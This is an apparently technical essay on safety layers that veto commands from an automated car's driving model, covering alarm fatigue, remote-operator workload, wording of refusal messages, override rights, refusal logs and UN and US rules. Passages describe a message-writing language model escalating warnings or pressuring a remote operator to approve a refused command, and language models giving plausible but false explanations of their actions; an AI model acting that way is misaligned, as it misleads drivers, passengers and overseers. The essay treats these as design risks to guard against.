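According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the new rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and its monitoring of cars in use. A manufacturer should therefore expect to defend its own escalation times with evidence. Some details remain open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal to delete an explanation from the draft because the wording implied differences between the two kinds of fallback that the working group had not fully explored. In September, UNECE's experts were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules.

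### How people respond to alarms

People who get many false alarms tend to ignore true ones as well. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues had 138 students do a manual task while responding to alarms, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, so they ignored most alarms when most were false. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies in 2007 and found that an automated aid that was right less than about 70% of the time was worse than no aid.

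To raise the warranted share from 0.28% in the base-rate example to 70%, the steps between the log and a warning would have to screen out about 99.9% of the false refusals and keep all the warranted ones. The 70% figure comes from a mixture of laboratory tasks and is not a standard for cars, but 0.28% is so far below it that passing every refusal on to the driver would fail under any plausible threshold.

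Early warnings can prevent more crashes than late ones, but the danger would more often have passed without them. In a driving simulator, John Lee and colleagues found in 2002 that an early collision warning cut distracted drivers' crashes by 81% compared with no warning, while a late one cut them by 50%. The warnings worked by getting drivers off the accelerator sooner and did not make them brake harder.

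Staged warnings let a vehicle alert the driver early, since a mild first signal does little harm if it proves unnecessary. In a 2004 simulator study, Lee and colleagues found that warnings that strengthened with the danger gave larger safety margins than single-stage ones and led to fewer inappropriate reactions to false warnings. *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) describes a handover experiment with a similar result. Drivers who heard a series of beeps several seconds before the handover left their other task earlier and looked at the road more than drivers who got a brief alert and an immediate transfer. Tabrez and colleagues point out that the car must be able to predict the handover to give such a warning. A veto layer can rarely predict its first refusal, but it can anticipate a closed road or a fog bank.

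Takeover times vary widely between people. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume control of a simulated car at 70 mph, with no hazard ahead. The median was 4.6 s for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 s for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 s. A 10 s limit is therefore enough for most drivers, but the car will sometimes begin to stop while a capable driver is still getting ready to take over.

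Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand the traffic. In a laboratory test, 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 s and then reconstructed the scene. They placed the other cars more accurately with longer viewing, up to 7 to 12 s, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 s. The takeover request can add to the problem by drawing the driver's eyes to the instrument panel. In one set of drives, drivers' attention to the road took more than 15 s to return to its level in manual driving.

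A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is in control. Regulation No. 157 accepts it as a response to a takeover request only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of the driver's gaze. The car should therefore keep its distance checks and emergency braking running after the handover. The regulation forbids switching off emergency braking when the lane keeping system hands over control.

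### Alarms that multiply or grow by themselves

A single fault can set off several alarms. Mud on a camera may trip the lane check, the path check and the distance check within the same second. If each has its own sound, the driver has to work out which one matters while the car is braking. The merging rule above would not combine these alarms, because the three refusals involve different limits. The layer needs a second rule that groups alarms by shared input, such as a camera, and presents only the one that requires the most urgent action. Regulation No. 171 similarly requires manufacturers to rank simultaneous messages by urgency, and lets them suppress or delay a warning about the driver's attention when another is already active.

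Grouping alerts can hide urgent ones. If the dirty camera fails just as a pedestrian steps out, a single message about the camera would leave out the pedestrian. An alert that calls for immediate action should always appear separately.

If a language model writes the messages and its input includes the conversation history, with its own earlier warnings and the layer's repeated refusal of the command, its wording may escalate from "slowing down" to "danger, take control now" even though the obstacle, speed and clearance have not changed. A passenger has no way to tell this from a real emergency. The escalation can happen because language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, and a run of repeated warnings reads like a worsening emergency.

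The state machine should therefore set the urgency, and the model should at most write the message for that level. Keeping the refusal count out of the model's input removes one cause of the drift toward more alarming messages. Developers can test for this drift by replaying the same refusal ten times with identical sensor data. If the tenth message is more alarming than the first, the earlier refusals are affecting the wording.

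The model that writes the messages should also have no objective that depends on the command being approved. If the same model proposes commands and explains refusals, its messages could become increasingly urgent and push a remote operator into approving a command that the layer has just refused.

### Remote operators who watch many cars

A level 4 car that can't continue driving depends on someone outside it, and that person usually has many other cars to help. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The fleet has grown by about half since then. Cruise said in November 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were getting help 2% to 4% of the time.

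Cruise's figures show how quickly the workload can rise. An assistant covering 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy for 30% of a shift. With 20 cars at 4%, that rises to 80%. If each assistant served a separate group of cars, a new request would then usually have to wait. A shared pool shortens the wait because all the assistants are unlikely to be busy at once.

A car should alert remote staff only when it has stopped or soon will, never because of a refusal alone. In the base-rate example, each car makes one false refusal every 2.8 hours. If cars reported every refusal, 3,000 of them would send staff 1,080 false alerts an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds.

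Even then, averages are a poor guide, because cars often get stuck for the same reason. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 s. About 25 assistants would be busy on average, so 70 could easily handle the requests. But if one event made 500 cars ask at once, those 70 would take about 3.5 minutes to get to the last request.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

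Merging therefore has to work across the fleet as well as within each car. If one dark junction holds up forty cars, the operator should see one alert listing all forty. The queue should also put a car stopped on a railway crossing ahead of one parked at the kerb, even if the parked car asked first. Each car also needs a default action while it waits, such as pulling out of the junction if it can do so safely, because the queue will be longest when traffic is worst.

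Assigning each operator fewer cars shortens queues, but it is expensive, and when the cars rarely need help, operators are left watching screens on which almost nothing happens. Uber's Tempe crash happened even though the operator had only one car to watch.

### Passengers who do not answer

Escalation rules usually treat a rider's silence as a sign of trouble, even though the rider may only be asleep. In *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, Carlson and Lung (2026) report that Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders, whom police and firefighters call "sleepers", in Waymo's first nine months there, or about 11 a month. Remote staff first speak through the car's speakers and look through its interior cameras. If the rider does not respond, company rules often require staff to call 911, and the crew that arrives has to assume the worst.

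One rider, Ditto Kasendar, fell asleep on a six-minute trip in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him and then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. The response was excessive for a sleeping rider, and it would have come far too late if he had been in cardiac arrest.

The number of calls does not show how many riders needed medical care, so it does not prove the calls were a mistake. Failing to get help for a dying passenger is much worse than waking a sleeping one, but each unnecessary call ties up a crew that may be needed elsewhere. Crews, like drivers, may also come to expect false alarms.

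In a better sequence, the car would try harder to wake the rider before involving anyone else. It can turn up the cabin lights, play a loud sound and ring the rider's phone. If the interior camera shows normal breathing and a relaxed posture, the company could send its own staff. Signs of distress should lead straight to an emergency call.

The timer should also depend on what happened before the rider stopped responding. After a gentle stop at the destination late at night, the rider is most likely asleep, and spending a few minutes trying to wake them does little harm if the camera shows nothing wrong. After a refusal that ended in hard braking or a collision, an unresponsive rider may have a head injury. The state machine should wait only seconds when an injury is possible, and it should send the remote operator the braking strength and any sign of impact with the request for help.

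Emergency crews also need a way to contact the company, since a stopped car may be in the way of the crew it has called. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require robotaxi companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan, after incidents in which their cars blocked first responders. Such a plan should give crews a direct line to someone with the authority to move the car, separate from the queue that passengers and other cars use.

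## Explaining a refusal to a driver, passenger or remote operator

When a vehicle refuses a command, it can report what the command was, what the vehicle did instead, why it refused, how certain that reason is, and what the person can do now. Hardly anyone needs all five at once, and the right selection depends on what the person can do and how long they have to do it.

### One refusal, three messages

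In the version of the running example where the model issues a 60 km/h command ten times, the car starts braking 0.45 s after the first refusal and is stationary at 3.1 s. People speak at roughly 2.5 words a second, so a spoken message that starts with the braking can fit about six words before the car stops. A twenty-word explanation would end more than 5 s after the stop.

| Recipient | Message | Timing |
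|---|---|---|
| Driver of a level 2 car | Spoken: "Braking, obstacle ahead." On the display: "Keep off the accelerator." | As the braking starts |
| Passenger in a driverless car who had asked to go faster | Spoken: "Stopping for an obstacle ahead." Then: "The car couldn't speed up because something is blocking its lane. You don't need to do anything." | The first sentence during braking, the rest after the stop |
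| Remote operator | Written: "Stopped 3.5 m from an unidentified obstacle in lane. Lidar and camera agree, reading 0.1 s old. Refused 23 s ago: accelerate to 60 km/h (needed 30.1 m, had 28.5 m). Allowed now: wait, or pass on the left at walking pace." | 20 s after the stop, if the car is still stuck |

The driver's message leaves out the 60 km/h because the model, not the driver, commanded that speed, and a number would take time to interpret. It also leaves out the car's confidence level, because the driver can look up and see for themselves. Only the driver needs the warning that pressing the accelerator could override the braking.

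The passenger can't do anything about the obstacle, but will probably repeat the request if the car seems to have ignored it. If the passenger hadn't asked for anything, "Stopping for an obstacle ahead" would be enough.

The remote operator has more time but less context than the driver or passenger, and has to choose a command that the veto layer will accept. The current gap comes first in the operator's message because the figures from the refusal are 23 s old. Those figures are still worth including because they show that the layer refused the command over distance and not, say, a road rule. Of the three, only the operator can use details about certainty, such as which sensors agree and how old the reading is.

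### "How", "why" and when

The driver's message gives both the action and the reason because of an experiment reported in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). In the experiment, 64 people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, some drivers heard a spoken message saying only what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard only why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing.

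Drivers who heard only the "how" message drove badly. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reviews the experiment and reports that these drivers tried to take back control without understanding what the car was doing. Drivers liked the "why" message best. Hearing both messages together led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The safer driving justifies those feelings in a rare warning to a driver who might press the wrong pedal, but not in a message to a passenger, who can't make the drive any safer.

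Koo and colleagues' messages came before the car acted, and other work suggests that this timing matters. Lionel Robert's team at the University of Michigan compared explanations given before and after a simulated car's actions. In DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, he says that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much" for trust. Moritz Körber and colleagues (2018) put forty people through three takeovers each in a simulator and told half of them the reason for each takeover request afterwards. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, trust and acceptance did not fall, and the explanations improved people's understanding of the system.

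These findings are consistent if trust and understanding are separate. A late explanation seems to do little for trust, but it can still keep a driver from misunderstanding why the car acted. A veto layer often has to explain afterwards, because it can't delay an emergency stop. But if a passenger asks for more speed and the car detects a queue 200 m ahead, the car should explain before it slows down, because there is plenty of time.

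### How much detail, and what happens when it is wrong

Avetisyan and colleagues showed 340 people six short videos of an automated car doing something unexpected, such as stopping for a pedestrian hidden by a bus. One group got no explanation. The others got one of three levels of explanation, as text or as text with a voice. The lowest level was what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"). The middle level added what the detection meant (the pedestrian intends to cross), and the highest added a prediction ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian").

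Trust was highest at the middle level, and significantly higher there than with no explanation. The middle level also took more mental effort than the lowest level or no explanation. People who only read the text were less satisfied with the longest explanation than with the shorter ones, but adding a voice made the longest one more acceptable. This is weak evidence against reading out percentages, because the highest level was also the longest, and participants were watching 30 to 45 s clips at home with nothing else to do.

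*A Transparency Paradox?* by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the details are wrong. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride the explanations were vague, with "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van and "traffic sign" for a traffic light. On the other two they were specific, and exposed errors in what the car had recognised. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The errors never affected the driving, which was equally safe on all three rides. Participants then rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7:

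| Explanations | Feeling of safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, errors hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, about 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Participants were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. One was told that a cyclist was crossing when it was a pedestrian, and reported feeling slightly anxious and wanting to take over, but still feeling safe. Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car's perception is good. The ratings hardly support this, since the rides with vague explanations and accurate specific ones differ by 0.04 points on safety and 0.02 on anxiety. The written comments are better evidence, because ten people called the accurate specific explanations plausible and only two said so of the vague ones,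 which several found unintelligible or badly timed.

A roadworthy car should have an error rate far below 50%, but a refusal is more likely than ordinary driving to involve something the car has trouble recognising. The message should therefore be only as specific as the check. The stopping-distance check doesn't depend on what the object is, so "Obstacle ahead" is the full reason for the refusal. "Cyclist ahead" would add a classification from another part of the system, which could be wrong even when the refusal was right.

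Some findings conflict. In Avetisyan and colleagues' study, every level of explanation improved people's answers to questions about the traffic, and adding a voice improved them slightly more. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight displays with a baseline in an online study of 225 people. Abstract information made participants feel better informed but did not improve their measured awareness of the situation, and they preferred visual information without sound. One possible cause of the conflict is that Avetisyan and colleagues asked questions such as which road user was in front of the car, which an explanation that names a pedestrian partly answers. The preference for silent displays is a poor guide for urgent warnings, which have to reach a driver who isn't looking at the screen.

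*When2Talk* (2026), which reviews this research, lists perceived risk, timing, culture, correctness and the difficulty of the driving as influences on how people judge a car's explanations. With so many influences, a result from one simulator may not hold in another car. Most of these experiments also test explanations of something the car decided to do. Having a command refused may feel different from watching a car brake, and none of the experiments above tests whether it does.

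### Why the reason must come from the check

The check that refuses a command attaches a reason code, which is a fixed label for the limit the command broke. In the running example, the check attaches the code for stopping distance and the two distances it compared. Ordinary software then picks the sentence written for that code and recipient. With a control barrier function, the code should identify the limit that kept the filter from getting closer to the model's command. If a command breaks several limits, the message should give the one that determined the fallback.

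Fixed sentences are less restrictive than they seem. *X-Blocks* (2026) sorted natural-language explanations of driving into 32 categories and found that these explanations draw on a small set of reusable sentence patterns. A car can also play a recorded sentence immediately, while a model such as AUGUstus needs seconds to generate an explanation.

The alternative is to ask a language model afterwards why the car refused. The model can describe the scene, but it did not carry out the check and has no access to the calculation unless someone supplies it. Without it, the model will name something nearby that would plausibly explain the refusal.

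*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated car that gives the passenger an explanation when it overrides a request. The passenger can ask the car to drive faster, drive more comfortably or stop, and a trained network controls the speed. One language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with the request for a safety reason. If it does, another writes an explanation, choosing "the most safety-relevant nearby reason" from a summary of the surroundings. Explaining only the overrides is sensible. But the network outputs no reason for slowing the car, so the explanation is an informed guess.

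One example from Braoui and colleagues shows the risk of an explanation that sounds right but may not be true. The car sped up although the passenger had asked for comfort, and the explanation given was that it was accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". The simulated road had one lane in each direction and the car could not change lanes, so there was nothing to merge into. At best, this is a loose description of catching up with the car in front. Braoui and colleagues present it as a representative success. They judged the explanations by reading them, and did not test them with passengers or count how many were true, so a false explanation would pass if it sounded right.

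Other work finds similar faults. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested Video-LLaMA2, a model that answers questions about video, on four driving scenes. In one scene the model gave a wrong explanation and then could not answer a follow-up question that contrasted it with an alternative. Follow-up questions are useful for catching bad explanations, though a model can also give consistent answers in support of a wrong one. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always "A". Language models of the time began to choose "A" even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

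When a driving model writes its explanation before it plans, the explanation can influence the plan, but *GridDriver* (2026) found only a small effect. It measured this by editing the text while keeping the camera images the same. Inserting a false warning of a stopped car shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.56 m on average, or 0.84 m when the model had no direct input about the car's own motion. Removing the explanation shortened the path by 0.10 m or 0.24 m, respectively. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 m in three seconds, so the explanation is far from being the reason for the plan. The paper also shows a case where the explanation gives the wrong cause for the model's action.

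A language model can still translate the message, adjust its tone or answer a passenger's follow-up questions, as long as it takes the cause only from the reason code and its numbers. Software should check the object, distance and action in the model's answer against the reason code and numbers, and use the fixed sentence if they differ.

A reason code identifies the limit that the command broke, but it can't show whether the sensor reading was accurate or why the model proposed a bad command. A learned veto layer, such as the one Waymo describes as AI-based, may not be able to produce a meaningful code.

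### The Motional and MIT system

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) addresses why the planner chose its path, which a reason code does not explain. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), gives the details.

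The original planner generates several candidate paths, gives each a score for how human the driving looks, and follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the scoring step with two smaller ones:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r_i = R(c_i), \qquad \text{follow the path with the largest } r_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the planner's internal description of path $i$, which people can't read. $C$ turns it into probabilities for named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and $R$ calculates the score from those probabilities alone, so a concept shown on the dashboard did contribute to the choice of path. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, contrasts this with natural-language explanations, which are easy to understand but may not be accurate.

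In a road test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. CW-Net showed "approaching stopped vehicle". When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The explanation correctly described why the planner stopped the car, but the stopped vehicle didn't exist. Such errors may be common, because on test data only 23% of the concepts that CW-Net reported were correct on average, though it found 77% of those present.

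In another test, the planner kept choosing paths that would have hit a cyclist, and the car's rule-based safety systems overruled it each time without anyone in the car knowing. Because the car always stopped safely, the driver had good reason to think that the planner was allowing for cyclists. But the driver noticed that the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers discovered the overrides later. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes them as emergency braking that started when the car got too close.

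The driver had to infer the problem from a low number on a screen. A reason code from the rule-based system would have reported it directly, such as "Planner's path refused: collision with cyclist". Unlike an ordinary driver, a safety driver testing a model should see every refusal, because a car that stops smoothly after a refusal looks the same as one whose model drove well.

Kenny and colleagues then described the three test situations to 120 people online. Half saw CW-Net's explanations and half saw generic ones, and all rated how far they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken theory. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference, which shows that people revise a wrong belief when they see evidence against it. But the researchers chose situations in which the driver's first guess was wrong, and they measured people's opinions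 rather than their driving.

### What remote operators said about giving commands

A remote operator can drive a car with a wheel and pedals, or give it a command such as "bypass from left" and leave the driving to the car. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed a tablet interface for the second method and tested it with 14 specialists, most of whom had operated unmanned ground vehicles in the army. Over a video call, the participants clicked through a 175-screen prototype and dealt with three situations: police blocking the road, a busy junction, and an obstacle in the lane.

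All but one thought that guiding a car by such commands was realistic and desirable. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would still need manual driving. Their complaints are more useful for designing a refusal message:

- **Irrelevant options.** Four participants didn't want to use the suggested U-turn at the busy junction, because it would not get the car into the traffic it had to join.
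- **Vague commands.** After "progress slowly", participants couldn't tell whether the car would move a fixed distance and stop or keep going.
- **Missing context.** Operators join in the middle of an event. They liked seeing the road signs that the car had already passed, and several wanted to control the cameras and look behind the car.
- **Plans that go out of date.** One pointed out that drawing a route creates "something static in a dynamic world".

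The interface suggests commands based on the car's diagnosis of why it is stuck. After a refusal, the reason code can provide that diagnosis, and the veto layer can test each suggestion before the operator sees it. In the running example, the list would leave out "continue" because the layer would refuse it again. Every option should include an end point, as in "move forward 2 m, then stop". Since the road can change while the operator reads, the layer has to repeat the check when the operator chooses an option.

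The prototype was not connected to a vehicle, so the study can't show whether operators would choose well under pressure or how they would react when a car refused their command. When a car refuses a remote operator's command, the operator needs the same kind of message described earlier, but with their own command included.

### Declining a request

Research on robots that refuse instructions offers a way to sort refusals by what the person can do next. *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, 2015) describes a robot that makes five checks before obeying. It checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether the person has the authority to ask, and whether doing it would break a rule, such as a rule against causing harm.

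The right response to a refusal depends on the reason for it. If the car has no overtaking manoeuvre, the passenger should stop asking. If the gap in traffic is too small, the passenger can wait. If only the company can authorise freeway travel, the passenger needs to contact the company. "I can't do that" doesn't tell the passenger which of these applies.

In one demonstration, Briggs and Scheutz's robot stood near the edge of a table and refused to walk forward because it would fall. It walked after the person promised to catch it, because this new information removed its reason for refusing. In another demonstration, it refused to switch off its obstacle detection because the person had no authority to order that.

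The tone of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. Ryan Blake Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams (2019) showed people a robot that declined unethical commands, sometimes with a mild question and sometimes with a blunt rebuke. When the bluntness didn't fit the offence, people found the robot too harsh or too polite, and liked it less. A passenger who asks for 60 km/h usually hasn't seen the obstacle, so a plain reason without a lecture is best. A passenger who tells the car to drive at someone should get a blunt refusal. Braoui and colleagues' system ends one of its explanations with "Your safety is my top priority!", which adds nothing in either case.

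Jackson and Williams also found that a robot that asks a clarifying question about an immoral command can seem willing to carry it out. Braoui and colleagues' system asks such a question every time ("You want me to [action], is this correct?") before the car acts. If the car then refuses, the passenger has confirmed the request needlessly. It would be better to check first whether the car can carry out the request, and ask for confirmation only if it can.

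"Stop" is the one request that should never wait for confirmation. The system interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly, but it took a "stop" as a wish for more comfort. A question would let the passenger correct the error, but a car at 50 km/h travels 42 m during a three-second exchange. The car should start slowing down at anything that might mean "stop" and ask afterwards.

### When a person may insist

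A person should be able to overrule a refusal when only their own comfort or plans are at stake, or when they know something relevant that the car can't sense. Repeating a request more forcefully adds no information, which is one reason to keep the veto layer out of the conversation. A persistent passenger may talk a language model into trying again, but the veto layer will still compare the same two distances, 30.1 m and 28.5 m.

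| Limit the command broke | Who may overrule it | What that person must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Passenger | A clear request, which lapses at the end of the trip |
| Purpose of the trip | Passenger who booked it | The new destination or the stop to skip |
| Agreement with the request | Whoever made the request | A choice between the possible meanings |
| Road rule | Remote operator | The reason, such as a fallen tree that the car can pass only by crossing a solid line |
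| Permitted area | Remote operator with specific authority | The reason, such as a police diversion, and where the exception ends |
| Stopping distance | Nobody | An operator may correct what the car believes about the object, and the car then repeats the check |
| Physical limits of the car | Nobody | Nothing would help |

A level 2 driver is a special case because they can always take over and steer or brake. Taking over changes who is driving but does not reverse the refusal.

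Stopping distance is the difficult row. If the obstacle in the running example is an empty cardboard box, a lidar can't distinguish it from a solid one, but a person looking through the camera probably can. Tener and Lanir's prototype lets an operator select an object in the scene and mark it as something the car may drive over. This control is powerful because it removes from consideration the one object the veto layer was keeping the car from hitting.

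A safe confirmation would require the car to be stationary, because a moving car could reach the box before anyone had judged a picture and replied. The operator selects the box and gives the reason. The interface then states exactly what the car will do, such as "Drive over the object 3.5 m ahead at 5 km/h, then stop", and the operator confirms with a different control, so that a double tap can't approve it by accident. The layer ignores only that object, repeats all its other checks with new readings, and cancels the approval if the object moves, if anything else enters the lane, or after 10 s.

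The low speed makes a mistake tolerable. With the example's brakes and delay, a car at 5 km/h stops within about 0.6 m. If the operator sees a problem and the stop command takes another second to arrive, the car still stops within 2 m. The car should instead drive round the box if there is room, because the operator could be wrong about what is inside it.

Some refusals should hold even when a remote operator has a good view. If the car may have hit a person, someone at the scene has to look before it moves. An operator also shouldn't be able to switch off the whole veto layer to get past one refusal. If the only override is a general one, staff will use it to get past cardboard boxes, and the car will then have no protection from anything else in its path.

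People may also insist less when refusals are gentler. A Princeton University team had 83 people drive in a simulator with no safety filter, with one that intervened only at the last moment, or with a driver-centred one that made smaller, earlier corrections. The driver-centred filter kept failures near zero, and people who used it felt more in control than those with the last-moment filter. Participants steered the car themselves, so the result applies most directly to level 2. For a passenger, the equivalent would be a car that slows well before an obstacle and explains why before anyone asks it to go faster.

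## Recording refusals and testing the veto layer

Although a passenger needs only one sentence about a refusal, an engineer who has to judge months later whether it was right needs enough data to run the same check again.

### The record of one refusal

Or proposes a common record for every command that a layer checks, called an authorization event:

$$\xi_t = (o_{\le t},\ a_t,\ s_t,\ C_t,\ e_t,\ \rho_t,\ f_t)$$

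Here $o_{\le t}$ is the sensor history, $a_t$ the proposed command, $s_t$ the estimated state of the car and its surroundings, and $C_t$ the set of limits in force. The evidence $e_t$, such as the age of each reading, indicates how far to trust the estimate. The decision $\rho_t$ is to authorize, modify, block, fall back or escalate, and $f_t$ is the fallback. Or's company, STATE16, may have a commercial interest in such layers. The review contains no experiment, so it doesn't show that these fields are enough to reconstruct a real incident.

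The record's most useful feature is that it covers approved commands as well as refused ones. When the layer misses a hazard, it approves the command, so a log of refusals alone would omit every missed hazard. Keeping full evidence for 120,000 checks an hour would be impractical, but a car can hold the last 30 s of evidence in memory and save it whenever the layer refuses a command, the car brakes hard, a person takes over or something touches the car.

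Or's list of fields also includes timings, software versions and reason codes. It includes a field for passing the decision to a person but lacks one for what that person did. The record below adds the alerts, the human response and the outcome. It describes the running example in a level 2 car whose model outputs a command for 60 km/h ten times in a row. The times of day, driver's response and version numbers are invented.

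| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and episode | 14:02:07.31, first of ten refusals with the same cause |
| Proposed command | Accelerate from 50 to 60 km/h |
| Sensor evidence | Stopped obstacle at 30 m, lidar and camera agree, reading 0.04 s old, 1.5 m subtracted for error and age |
| Limit broken | Stopping distance: needed 30.1 m, had 28.5 m |
| Reason code | STOPPING_DISTANCE |
| Decision time | 0.01 s, against a deadline of 0.03 s |
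| Fallback | Hold 50 km/h, then brake at 6 m/s² from 0.45 s |
| Alerts sent | Spoken warning and display text at 0.45 s |
| Human response | Foot off the accelerator at 1.3 s, no takeover |
| Outcome | Stationary at 3.1 s, 3.5 m from the obstacle, no contact |
| Versions | Driving model 4.2, veto layer 1.8, limit settings 37, lidar calibration of December 3 |

The two distances explain the decision but don't show whether it was right. Only the stored lidar points and camera image can show whether the obstacle was a reflection. If the road was wet, the limit settings would show that the layer had used a dry-road braking rate of 6 m/s², so the car had less room than the layer calculated.

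The veto layer should record each refusal itself, in storage that neither the driving model nor the company's staff can edit. Such a log would make it easier to detect an omission like the one in Cruise's report to NHTSA, which did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### What UN and US rules require

Cars that meet UN rules for automated driving carry a data storage system, which TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box. It logs time-stamped flags that show, for example, whether the automated system was in control, when an emergency manoeuvre began and whether the car issued a takeover request. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* also lists exits from the permitted area and fallback responses. The car must also store a continuous series of measurements around a triggering event such as a collision. An April 2026 correction to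 the draft rules, described by GlobalAutoRegs, requires camera images from 7 s before the trigger to 7 s after it.

These requirements are part of UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives parties to the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party.

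Neither the list of flags nor the guidance names a refused command as something to record. The nearest item is in the older Regulation No. 157, which requires a level 3 car to store an aborted lane change. A refusal therefore enters the UN record only through its effects:

| What happens in the running example | UN data storage | US crash-reporting order |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal, and the model corrects itself | Nothing specific to the refusal | Not covered |
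| Ten refusals and hard braking, no contact | Probably a flag for the emergency manoeuvre, without the refused command or the reason | Not covered |
| The car behind runs into the braking car | Collision data and images | Covered if the crash meets the order's criteria |

This gap partly reflects the purpose of the rules. UNECE records that the expert group wanted the data to show how safely such cars perform overall and when the automated system was in control, and considered liability secondary. Data on refusals would help assess safety, but TRL notes that it is difficult to define a data set for near misses.

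A reason code would be a more precise recording trigger than short time to collision or sudden deceleration, because it identifies the limit that the command broke. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a European Commission proposal from November 2025 to start recording when time to collision gets short, and a position paper on the proposal from OICA and CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers. A threshold of 2 s would start recording in the running example within 0.2 s of the first refusal. But a car braking gently at 3 m/s² to stop 2 m behind a queue also falls below 2 s, at about 39 km/h, so the system would record at almost every red light. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) makes a similar objection to using sudden deceleration as a trigger in lorries and buses, arguing that it is too sensitive for data that the vehicle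 must keep for several months.

Outsiders need to be able to read whatever data the car stores. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. A company could usefully apply the same rule to its refusal log.

In the United States, Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes that meet specified criteria, according to the Department of Transportation. It covers automated driving systems and level 2 assistance active within 30 s of the crash. The third amended version took effect on June 16, 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline and allows five calendar days after a company receives notice of a crash, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework*. The order's basic structure is unchanged, although some duties are lighter, according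 to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

The order therefore doesn't cover a refusal without a crash, however good or bad the refusal was. It does cover some harm from false refusals, because it has long counted a car as involved if its braking contributed to a collision between others. A refusal can also matter under recall law, which covers safety defects even when nobody has crashed. Zoox's recall over smoke followed an incident without injuries.

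### Testing in four stages

Testing should begin where a wrong decision can cause no harm and then move towards the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new global technical regulation similarly requires manufacturers to provide virtual, track and real-world tests.

Engineers first test the layer by replaying recorded sensor data and commands, with the original time stamps and delays, to see which commands it would have refused. If the recorded car carried out one of these commands without trouble, the refusal was probably false. Replay is also the cheapest way to check a new software version, because engineers can compare its decisions with the previous version's and look for an explanation wherever they differ. However, the recording doesn't change in response to the layer's decisions. If the layer brakes at second 5, the data after that still come from a car that didn't brake.

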